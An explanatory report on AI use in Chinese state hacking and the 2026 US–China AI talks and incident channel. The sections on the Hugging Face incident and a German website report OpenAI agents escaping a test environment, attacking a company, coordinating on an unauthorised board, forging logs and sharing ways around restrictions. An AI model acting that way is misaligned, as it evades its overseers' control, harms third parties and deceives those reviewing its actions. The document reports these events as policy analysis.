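Many of these counts, including TeamT5's, come from companies that sell protection against hackers. TrendAI (2026), the business arm of the security company Trend Micro, calls itself "the global AI security leader" in the press release announcing its findings on AI and state hacking. A company with that slogan has an obvious reason to look for AI in attacks and publicise it. But S2W also sells security, and it published a rise of only 7.5 percent.

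The commercial interest casts more doubt on the doubling than on the finding that Chinese hackers use AI, because several organisations reached that finding separately. TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) found China-aligned groups using generative AI to improve exploits and build malicious software. In *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* (2026), Hunt.io describes following servers connected with TencShell, a remote-control program with suspected Chinese links, to an open folder of attack scripts, logs and victims' source code. Unit 42 recovered the Zhuhai operator's files. All three had their evidence before Bloomberg's article appeared.

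By then there was also official evidence. Taiwan's digital ministry had confirmed on 13 August that the July attack took place, according to CNA's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). The ministry has no product to sell, though Taiwan's government has a political interest in drawing attention to such attacks.

This agreement is good evidence that AI had become a normal part of Chinese hacking by the summer of 2026. It provides very little evidence about the number of attacks, because one exposed folder can prove that a group used DeepSeek but not how many attacks the group would have made without it.

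AI may also make attack counts less reliable. Five of the seven families of remote-access programs that Bitdefender attributed to SilkParasite were new to researchers, according to Lawfare's *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*. If other groups become as hard to recognise, researchers will fail to attribute some attacks to them, and a count like TeamT5's could be too low.

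## How cyberattacks got onto the agenda of the US–China talks

American officials had connected talks with China to the risk of cyberattacks as early as May, before Bloomberg published TeamT5's findings, and the AI model that worried them most came from California. Eleven days after Bloomberg's story, Reuters reported that the United States wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks with China, but the timing alone does not show that the first story led to the second.

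### Mythos and the bank chiefs

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company did not release it to the general public and worked with about 50 partners to find flaws in important programs before attackers could. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, reported that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity.

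Finding flaws used to be the slow part of this work. Anthropic writes that progress now depends on how quickly people can verify, disclose and repair them. An attacker with a similar model wouldn't have to disclose or repair anything. Until defenders caught up, that attacker would have many ways into systems whose owners didn't know about the flaws.

On 7 April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, chair of the US central bank, called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting at the Treasury. According to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), they wanted the banks to prepare for the risks from Mythos and similar models. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on Fox News. Named officials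 have confirmed few of the other steps that led to the talks.

Within a month Bessent was also leading American preparations for AI talks with China. He already dealt with Beijing on economic matters and could have got the job for that reason alone, so his role doesn't show that the talks were about cyberattacks from the start.

### The Beijing summit in May

On 6 May the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official AI talks, and Reuters relayed the story the same day. The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI* lists the risks that regular meetings could address, according to the Journal: unexpected behaviour by AI models, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state actors using open-source tools. The last risk is close to the subject of Bloomberg's article, published three and a half months later. But "non-state" excludes the groups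 that TeamT5 considers state-affiliated, and "open-source tools" could mean ordinary hacking programs as well as models like DeepSeek's.

White House officials acknowledged that systems like Mythos made a channel of communication with China essential, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. Officials quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) attributed the renewed interest in an emergency channel to alarm about Mythos in both capitals. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in the same article that the Trump administration had shown little interest in such talks until "the past few weeks".

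The worry about a future Chinese equivalent of Mythos also dates from May. On the eve of the summit, Singer (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found flaws that experts had missed for decades. Singer, who studies China at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon.

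On 14 May, during the summit, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Semafor quoted him as saying the aim was to ensure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Lawder, who covered the interview for Reuters, connected the protocol with officials' fear that criminals or terrorists would use Mythos to disrupt markets and the financial system. Bessent also spoke in the interview about helping banks repair the flaws in their systems, so cyberattacks were clearly a large part of the protocol's purpose, though his words could also cover other dangers, such as terrorists using AI to design a biological weapon.

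The official documents are much vaguer. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers Boeing aircraft, beef and rare earths but doesn't mention AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but its spokesperson names no particular risk in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Yet Bessent ranked the planned talks among the summit's three most important achievements, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese AI policy. The evidence for a cyber focus in May therefore comes from what American officials told reporters, not from a text both governments had accepted.

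Some Chinese scholars also raised the subject. In an essay of 14 May, summarised in the newsletter, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted cooperation to focus on high-risk issues such as cyberattacks and the protection of critical infrastructure. Two days earlier, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had warned that AI was giving non-state actors new means of attack, and that one country could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack by the other.

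By then, the debate included the narrower worry that Chinese state hackers use AI. On 12 May, Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) mentioned the espionage campaign that Anthropic had disclosed the previous November. It also noted that the National Security Agency, which carries out much of America's electronic espionage, was already testing Mythos. Because both countries were exploring these models for attack, neither was well placed to ask the other for restraint.

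### From the July report to the September agenda

Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks of the summit, but they took longer. On 14 July, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) urged the governments to limit the talks to shared technical risks, including cybersecurity threats, and to leave out open-source policy.

A week later Reuters reported, citing five unnamed people, that the talks would take place in September. The agenda was still undecided, but according to Reuters both governments were weighing how to regulate models that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Reuters also reported that Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to China's best models because of concerns about what Mythos could do for hackers. Quartz (2026), which summarised the Reuters report, added that Washington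 was exploring whether to restrict American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. So the United States was already worried about those models a month before Bloomberg's article, though Quartz doesn't specify whether hacking was the reason.

On 4 September, Reuters published the first detailed account of the agenda in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026). It reported that the United States wanted the two countries to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. Washington had also suggested that American and Chinese AI companies "police themselves" and share information to prevent attacks involving AI. It was worried that a future Chinese model could match Mythos's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and it wanted to raise its complaint that Chinese companies distil American models.

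In April, CAISI estimated that Chinese AI models were about eight months behind American ones. If that gap held, a Chinese equivalent of Mythos would appear around the end of 2026, so the negotiators would have been preparing for a model that was still a few months away. The hackers in Bloomberg's article were using much weaker models that already existed.

On 6 September the Japanese news organisation Nikkei published its own account, which TNW's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* summarises. Nikkei put ways of curbing AI-directed cyberattacks at the top of the list of issues the United States would raise when President Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September. Reuters described a separate dialogue led by Bessent. The two accounts agree on Washington's concerns, but only Nikkei's puts cyberattacks first.

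Nikkei also reported that Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, had suggested monitoring the activity of AI agents in real time under a joint framework. Mundie was acting independently of the administration. But Chen describes him as an important go-between who had been sounding out Chinese counterparts about American proposals, so it is hard to separate his ideas from the government's.

### The denial and the unnamed sources

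The White House disputed the date of the dialogue. A later version of Chen's article, published by The Jerusalem Post as *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, quotes an official as saying, "There is currently no planned AI-related meeting in mid-September." In the first version, a Treasury spokesperson said the two sides "may meet in October".

Neither statement contradicts the reported agenda. They don't necessarily contradict the sources about the timing either, because governments can prepare for a meeting before formally scheduling it. Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng on 20 September, so the sources' date was closer than the Treasury's. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed to continue talks on AI safety.

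The reports were roughly right about the date, but that doesn't confirm their account of the agenda. Reuters had two sources briefed on the planning, but only one of them described what the American side wanted to raise, including the monitoring of attacks, the proposal for AI companies and the worry about a Chinese equivalent of Mythos. Nikkei relied on people familiar with the preparations, who may have included the same person. TNW had not verified either account, and Reuters' sources cautioned that the agenda could still change. The reported agenda is probably accurate in outline, since it fits what Bessent and other officials had said since May, but the order and wording of the items are less certain.

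### The Hugging Face incident

Immediately after describing the American proposals, Chen's article mentions an attack by AI agents. This was the July hack of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. The attackers were agents built on OpenAI's models, not Chinese hackers. The models had broken out of the environment where OpenAI was testing them.

The scale of the AI attack on Hugging Face became clear on 26 August, when OpenAI and two independent research organisations published reports on it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). One of the organisations, METR, which studies what AI systems can do, found that about 700 agents had attacked the company over six days (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*). People had previously thought one or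 two agents were responsible. METR also found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Reuters reported that the attackers forged logs to cover their tracks.

OpenAI said the agents were trying to complete cybersecurity tests, including ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws without help. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model were involved, and that the research model was the main driver of the intrusion. OpenAI also found evidence that its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour that contributed to the attack.

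Reuters connected the Hugging Face attack with the talks, and the connection makes sense. The phrase "AI-directed cyberattacks" fits that attack better than it fits most of TeamT5's cases, in which people apparently ran the operation and gave a model some of the work. The incident also gave both governments reason to fear attacks that could happen regardless of what either intended. If the same 700 agents had attacked a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might have taken it for an American operation, the kind of mistake Xiao had warned about in May. Singer told Reuters that both sides wanted to be sure they could manage a crisis that crossed borders.

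A second incident strengthened the case for monitoring. The day Reuters described the agenda, it also reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website that spring and used it to exchange messages. Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, writes that the agents made roughly 18,000 posts and shared ways around their restrictions. According to TNW, this went on for two months before two outside researchers noticed. Chen's description of agents acting "for months undetected by humans" fits the German website much better than the six-day attack on Hugging Face.

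TNW goes further than Reuters and attributes the talks' agenda to these incidents. It writes that the two countries announced the talks in July without an agenda and had one "two months and two agent breakouts later". But China had confirmed the talks in May, and the July article already named cyberattacks among the risks the governments were weighing. Chen doesn't quote anyone involved in the preparations saying that the Hugging Face incident put cyberattacks on the agenda. The Jerusalem Post's version says in a subheading that the incidents added "urgency", and the evidence supports about that much.

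The incident is also awkward for the American side. Khalid points out that neither attack involved a Chinese model, laboratory or engineer. American safeguards also hindered the victim's investigation. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face first tried commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code. The company then turned to a Chinese open-weight model. Such models are also useful to hackers because they refuse fewer requests.

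### Whether the hacking findings influenced the agenda

No official or reporter appears to have publicly connected TeamT5's findings with the agenda. Neither Chen's article nor TNW's summary of Nikkei's report mentions TeamT5 or DeepSeek. Bloomberg's article, as carried by NDTV, doesn't mention the talks. It describes American national security officials as increasingly anxious, but attributes their anxiety to models from Anthropic and OpenAI that had escaped from tests.

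This silence is only moderately good evidence against influence, because officials don't usually say which news stories they have read. TeamT5 has American clients and may have told some of them about its findings long before August, so Washington could have learned of them before they were published. American intelligence agencies also monitor Chinese hackers and may have learned of their use of DeepSeek on their own.

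Washington proposed monitoring attacks jointly with Beijing. This makes more sense as a response to criminals or runaway agents, which threaten both countries, than as a response to evidence of attacks by hackers working for Beijing, since China would then be helping to watch its own spies. American delegates seem to have presented the danger as a shared one. One person familiar with a recent meeting told Nikkei that the delegates had warned senior Chinese officials not to rely on China's internet censorship system for protection from AI risks.

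The Americans may have intended the talks on monitoring to lead to a conversation about Chinese hackers, since cooperative language lets a negotiator raise a complaint without embarrassing the other side. The two countries reached a cybersecurity agreement in 2015, and before the May summit some analysts suggested a similar commitment to reduce malicious activity that uses AI. But the Americans were willing to bring up distillation, an open accusation against Chinese companies, and neither Reuters nor TNW reports a comparable item about state-affiliated hackers.

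The best argument that Bloomberg's article had some influence is that the agenda became more specific between 21 July and 4 September, and the article appeared within those six weeks. So did several other events that could have had the same effect. Taiwan confirmed on 13 August that AI agents had broken into government systems. OpenAI and METR published their findings about Hugging Face two days after Bloomberg's article, and on the same day the US Justice Department seized the domains of a Chinese hacking contractor. The governments were also preparing for an approaching meeting, and agendas normally become more detailed as a meeting nears. The order of events doesn't show which of these made the agenda more specific. Eleven days is also a short time for officials to turn a news story into a proposal, agree on it among themselves and float it to another government.

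Cyber risk was under discussion by May, and nothing suggests that the September talks would have left it out without Bloomberg's article. The findings at most strengthened an existing concern. They may have given American officials a useful public example when arguing that Chinese models needed better safeguards. Bessent had already said in July that models from both countries should meet the same standards. But three weeks after the article, when Khalid gave an example of Chinese hacking that belonged on the agenda, it was Anthropic's 2025 case, in which the hackers had used Claude.

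## What Washington and Beijing want, and what the talks can do about such hacking

By mid-September 2026 both governments were willing to hold talks on AI. American officials wanted warnings of dangerous incidents without giving up any of their lead. Chinese officials wanted room to catch up, and they denied that their companies had been stealing from American ones.

### Washington's position

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, set out its position in a statement to Axios on 16 September. He was open to discussions on "avoiding shared risks and avoiding bifurcation of our two systems" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*). He didn't explain "bifurcation", which probably means the two countries' AI industries growing apart under separate rules. He also expected the talks to cover both open-weight and closed models, so DeepSeek's models were within their scope.

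The phrase "shared risks" fits criminals and runaway agents better than it fits hackers who work for Beijing.

American agencies had been much more hostile eight days earlier, when the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued their advisory on distillation. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* lists the six companies they accused: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok since 2024, and that the Chinese government was likely aware of it, which is a weaker charge than saying the government directed it.

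According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests over many providers so that none would see the whole pattern, and sent some through third-party services that hide who is asking. The hacker in Zhuhai used a similar relay to reach Claude and Codex. If American companies got better at spotting such relays, they would hinder both Chinese developers and Chinese hackers, and they wouldn't need Beijing's consent. The agencies advised American developers to improve detection, change how their models respond to suspected distillers, and share intelligence between organisations.

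Washington also set limits on what it would agree to. President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Bessent came closest to TeamT5's subject in a CNBC interview on 20 November. According to Reuters' account, carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He didn't specify who was carrying out the attacks. His remedy was competition, although he had just returned from a summit with the Chinese president.

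A technical lead can help defenders find and repair flaws first, but anyone who already has DeepSeek can keep using it. The lead can also help attackers, since Slime22 and GTG-1002 both used Claude.

### Beijing's position

Lim and Kok report that China called the distillation accusation "groundless". Its embassy rejected Google's September findings about Chinese hackers. Chinese authorities also accuse the United States of hacking. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time. American negotiators who raise Chinese hacking can therefore expect their Chinese counterparts to raise the NSA's hacking in response.

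Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. On 14 September its foreign ministry criticised American AI companies' calls for a slowdown, which the White House didn't want either, and warned against "fear-mongering". The ministry also called for the "open and inclusive development of AI". This is compatible with releasing open-weight models, but it doesn't address the charge that hackers benefit from such releases.

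The United States restricts sales of the advanced processors used to train and run AI models. China has most consistently wanted to reopen those controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told Lim and Kok that China sees a "zero sum" American mindset as the main problem.

Chinese officials would also rather settle the rules for AI at the United Nations, where Kratsios's objection to global governance would meet more opposition. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun repeated this preference on 28 September and said China was willing to keep talking with the United States, according to Xinhua's Japanese service. China News Service reports that another spokesperson, Mao Ning, called AI the common wealth of humanity and opposed closed, exclusive circles when asked in November about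 an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains.

### New York, 20 September

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase in Manhattan, with trade negotiators from both sides. The agenda covered AI, tariffs and rare earths. Afterwards Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent compared AI with other cross-border activities and wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency".

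The United States proposed an AI risk notification mechanism, according to the text of *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026), an Associated Press story, though Fortune's headline for it credits both countries with the idea. Beijing hadn't yet accepted the proposal. The Chinese negotiator Li Chenggang called the talks "not bad". Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive but didn't mention the mechanism.

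US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two sides had left chip controls out of the talks. This probably gave the Americans less to bargain with, because easier access to chips is the most obvious thing they could have offered in return for restraint by Chinese hackers or stricter rules for Chinese models. But there is a good reason to keep the subjects apart, because China would benefit at once from looser controls, while Washington would struggle to check whether Beijing was keeping a promise to restrain its hackers.

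Bessent said the next meeting on AI might take place in about two months. According to Stanciuc, the governments hadn't settled a date, place or format.

### Whether Beijing accepted the mechanism

Beijing accepted a version of it within a week. Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September, and both governments then published lists of what they had agreed. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", with the next exchange in November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes almost the same words from the White House fact sheet. The main difference is that the White House says both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while Xinhua's English list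 calls it AI.

The agreed wording is looser than what Bessent had described four days before. The notification mechanism he described suggests some duty to warn the other side, but the agreed communication channel may only give each government someone to call. The agreed text also omits the limit to incidents that affect national security. The White House didn't define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would tell the other.

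CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the issues the leaders left unresolved. They agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, which is separate from the AI channel.

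At the foreign ministry's briefing on 28 September, a foreign reporter suggested that the new mechanism followed the American preference for warnings between particular parties rather than China's preference for broad, multilateral rules. The reporter asked whether China was changing its position. According to the Russian news agency Sputnik, Guo restated China's support for the United Nations and its willingness to talk, but didn't address the comparison.

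### What happened in November

Chinese negotiators seem to have wanted the November round to fill in the missing details. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published an article on what the talks would cover, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The article attributed three aims to people close to the negotiations.

One aim was a common scale for grading AI risks, so that both governments would mean the same thing by a "major" risk or a serious loss of control. Another was agreement on which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it doesn't. They also wanted to make AI governance part of a wider framework that gave more countries a voice.

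This is more demanding than anything Bessent had described in public, because it includes deadlines and consequences. But the incidents it mentions involve models that escape or get out of control. A state-affiliated group that used DeepSeek and kept control of it would fall outside that description.

When a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, Mao referred the question to the responsible department, according to Beijing Daily. On 10 November Bessent spoke in New York about the coming summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the summit to advance the dialogue and the two countries to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert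 Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due on 17 November.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Xiong (2026) reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xiong's account doesn't mention military decisions. The agreement Bessent described concerns "major military actions", which would hardly cover stealing files from a technology company.

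It is unclear whether the AI dialogue held its promised November session. Neither AsiaOne nor Xiong mentions one, and no public report of one seems to have appeared by early December. Officials may have met without announcing it, or counted the discussion in Shenzhen as the session. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

That same week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. So Washington was moving further from granting Beijing's main request while the two governments discussed how to cooperate.

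### A protocol on non-state actors

In May, Bessent described a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. It wouldn't apply to state-affiliated groups, and it would focus on models more powerful than the DeepSeek ones that TeamT5 and the FBI found hackers using.

Contractors would be harder to classify. The Nanjing company behind QScan worked for the Chinese state, and the startup that CyCraft investigated sold tools to several hacking groups. If the protocol treated such companies as non-state actors, Beijing would have to act against firms that its own agencies may hire. If it treated them as part of the state, much of the Chinese hacking industry would be outside its scope.

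The protocol could still help against freelance hackers. The Zhuhai operator's agent attacked systems inside China, so Beijing has its own reasons to stop such hackers.

### Warnings between AI companies

The American proposal that AI companies share information about threats would work best when hackers use hosted models. OpenAI disabled an account that it believed was linked to the Zhuhai campaign, and the campaign's operator used DeepSeek through DeepSeek's own API. A warning from OpenAI might have led DeepSeek to look for the same person among its customers, but not among people running downloaded copies of its models.

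The distillation dispute makes this kind of sharing harder. A useful warning could show DeepSeek how OpenAI detects suspicious accounts, and American agencies accuse DeepSeek of evading such detection. OpenAI could reduce the risk by sending only facts about the attack, such as the addresses of the hackers' servers. But DeepSeek would still have to act on them, and it might not feel free to close the account of a group working for the Chinese government.

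Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the notification mechanism was missing the companies' involvement. This is a serious gap because AI companies will often know about an incident before their governments do. For example, OpenAI had the records of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so an American official could have warned another country only after OpenAI noticed the attack and reported it.

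### What a notification could achieve

A notification helps only if the government sending it knows about the incident and is willing to disclose it, and the government receiving it believes it and has time to respond.

An accident like the one at Hugging Face could meet these conditions. If the victim had been Chinese, Washington would have had a strong reason to explain that nobody had ordered the attack, and could have used OpenAI's records as evidence.

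Spying usually depends on the victim not knowing about it, so Beijing won't report its own state hackers to Washington, and Washington wouldn't report the NSA's operations to Beijing.

The victim's government could use the channel to complain, although EconoTimes describes Bessent's plan as one for each side to warn the other about its own models. Washington could, for example, ask Beijing about an intrusion in which the hackers used DeepSeek. But it can already do that through its embassy, and by asking, it would let the hackers' employer know they had been found.

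Beijing would probably deny the accusation, which it could do just as easily if the accusation were true. Its answer would be more credible if it came with something that takes effort to provide, such as server records or an arrest. A government might also use the channel to pass off a deliberate intrusion as the work of a runaway agent, a claim investigators could rarely disprove.

A warning's usefulness also depends on its timing. If the governments had agreed to report incidents within 24 hours of their start, a warning sent at the deadline would have reached Hugging Face with five days left in the six-day attack. It would have been too late to prevent the fastest Artex intrusions, in which hackers gained privileged access in under three hours. Even a late warning could help in an espionage case, because spies may stay in a network for months, but governments are least likely to send warnings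 about espionage.

The channel also leaves out Taiwan, where the known victims in TeamT5's cases were. Beijing claims the island, so it would be very unlikely to treat an American complaint on Taiwan's behalf as a report of an ordinary AI incident. Xi warned Trump about Taiwan at the Shenzhen meeting, so American officials might decide that raising these attacks would endanger the rest of the dialogue.

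### Testing models, and promises about hacking

Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods could affect later models, because a developer that tests a model before release can still decide to keep the weights private. If a Chinese company built a model as good at hacking as Mythos and offered it only as a hosted service, criminals and foreign hackers would not get a copy to run themselves.

Beijing might make this choice without American pressure, since in July Chinese authorities were reportedly already considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. But it would do little to hinder state-affiliated groups, because the Chinese government could ask the developer to give them access.

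A promise by each government to restrain its own hackers would address the problem more directly. In 2015 the two countries agreed not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for their companies. That agreement left out ordinary espionage against governments, which neither country wanted to give up. A new version that covered AI would probably leave it out too, but might apply to the kind of theft Huapi is known for. Neither government is known to have proposed such an agreement in these talks.

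### The case for modest gains

Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a more limited case for the mechanism. Sun told Lim and Kok that it could become the first arrangement between the two countries designed for AI crises. Sun thinks they don't need to trust each other first, only to accept that both are vulnerable. Named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would help each government find out what had happened and what the other intended before it miscalculated.

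This is a good argument, and it is somewhat relevant to Chinese hacking even though the mechanism wouldn't stop it. Investigators didn't know at first who had broken into the American intelligence agencies' system, for example. The more that criminals, spies and runaway agents use the same software, the easier it becomes to blame the wrong one. A channel might at least delay retaliation while investigators looked for better evidence.

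Harjani also thinks the mechanism could build confidence and is easily achievable, but doubts whether the governments will use it effectively. Earlier direct lines have a patchy record. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999 American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, which Washington called an accident. The Americans wanted to explain themselves, much as they would after an attack by a runaway agent. It therefore matters who answers the AI channel, but EconoTimes reports that public statements hadn't specified who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

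George Chen of The Asia Group considered the New York meeting a success because the two sides agreed to continue. Chen thinks substance will come only after they build some trust, and that later meetings could take up harder subjects such as distillation and the use of AI as a weapon. Those subjects could presumably include state hacking. But in Shenzhen two months later, Chen thought the governments might want to start with farm trade because it was more straightforward than AI and chips, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
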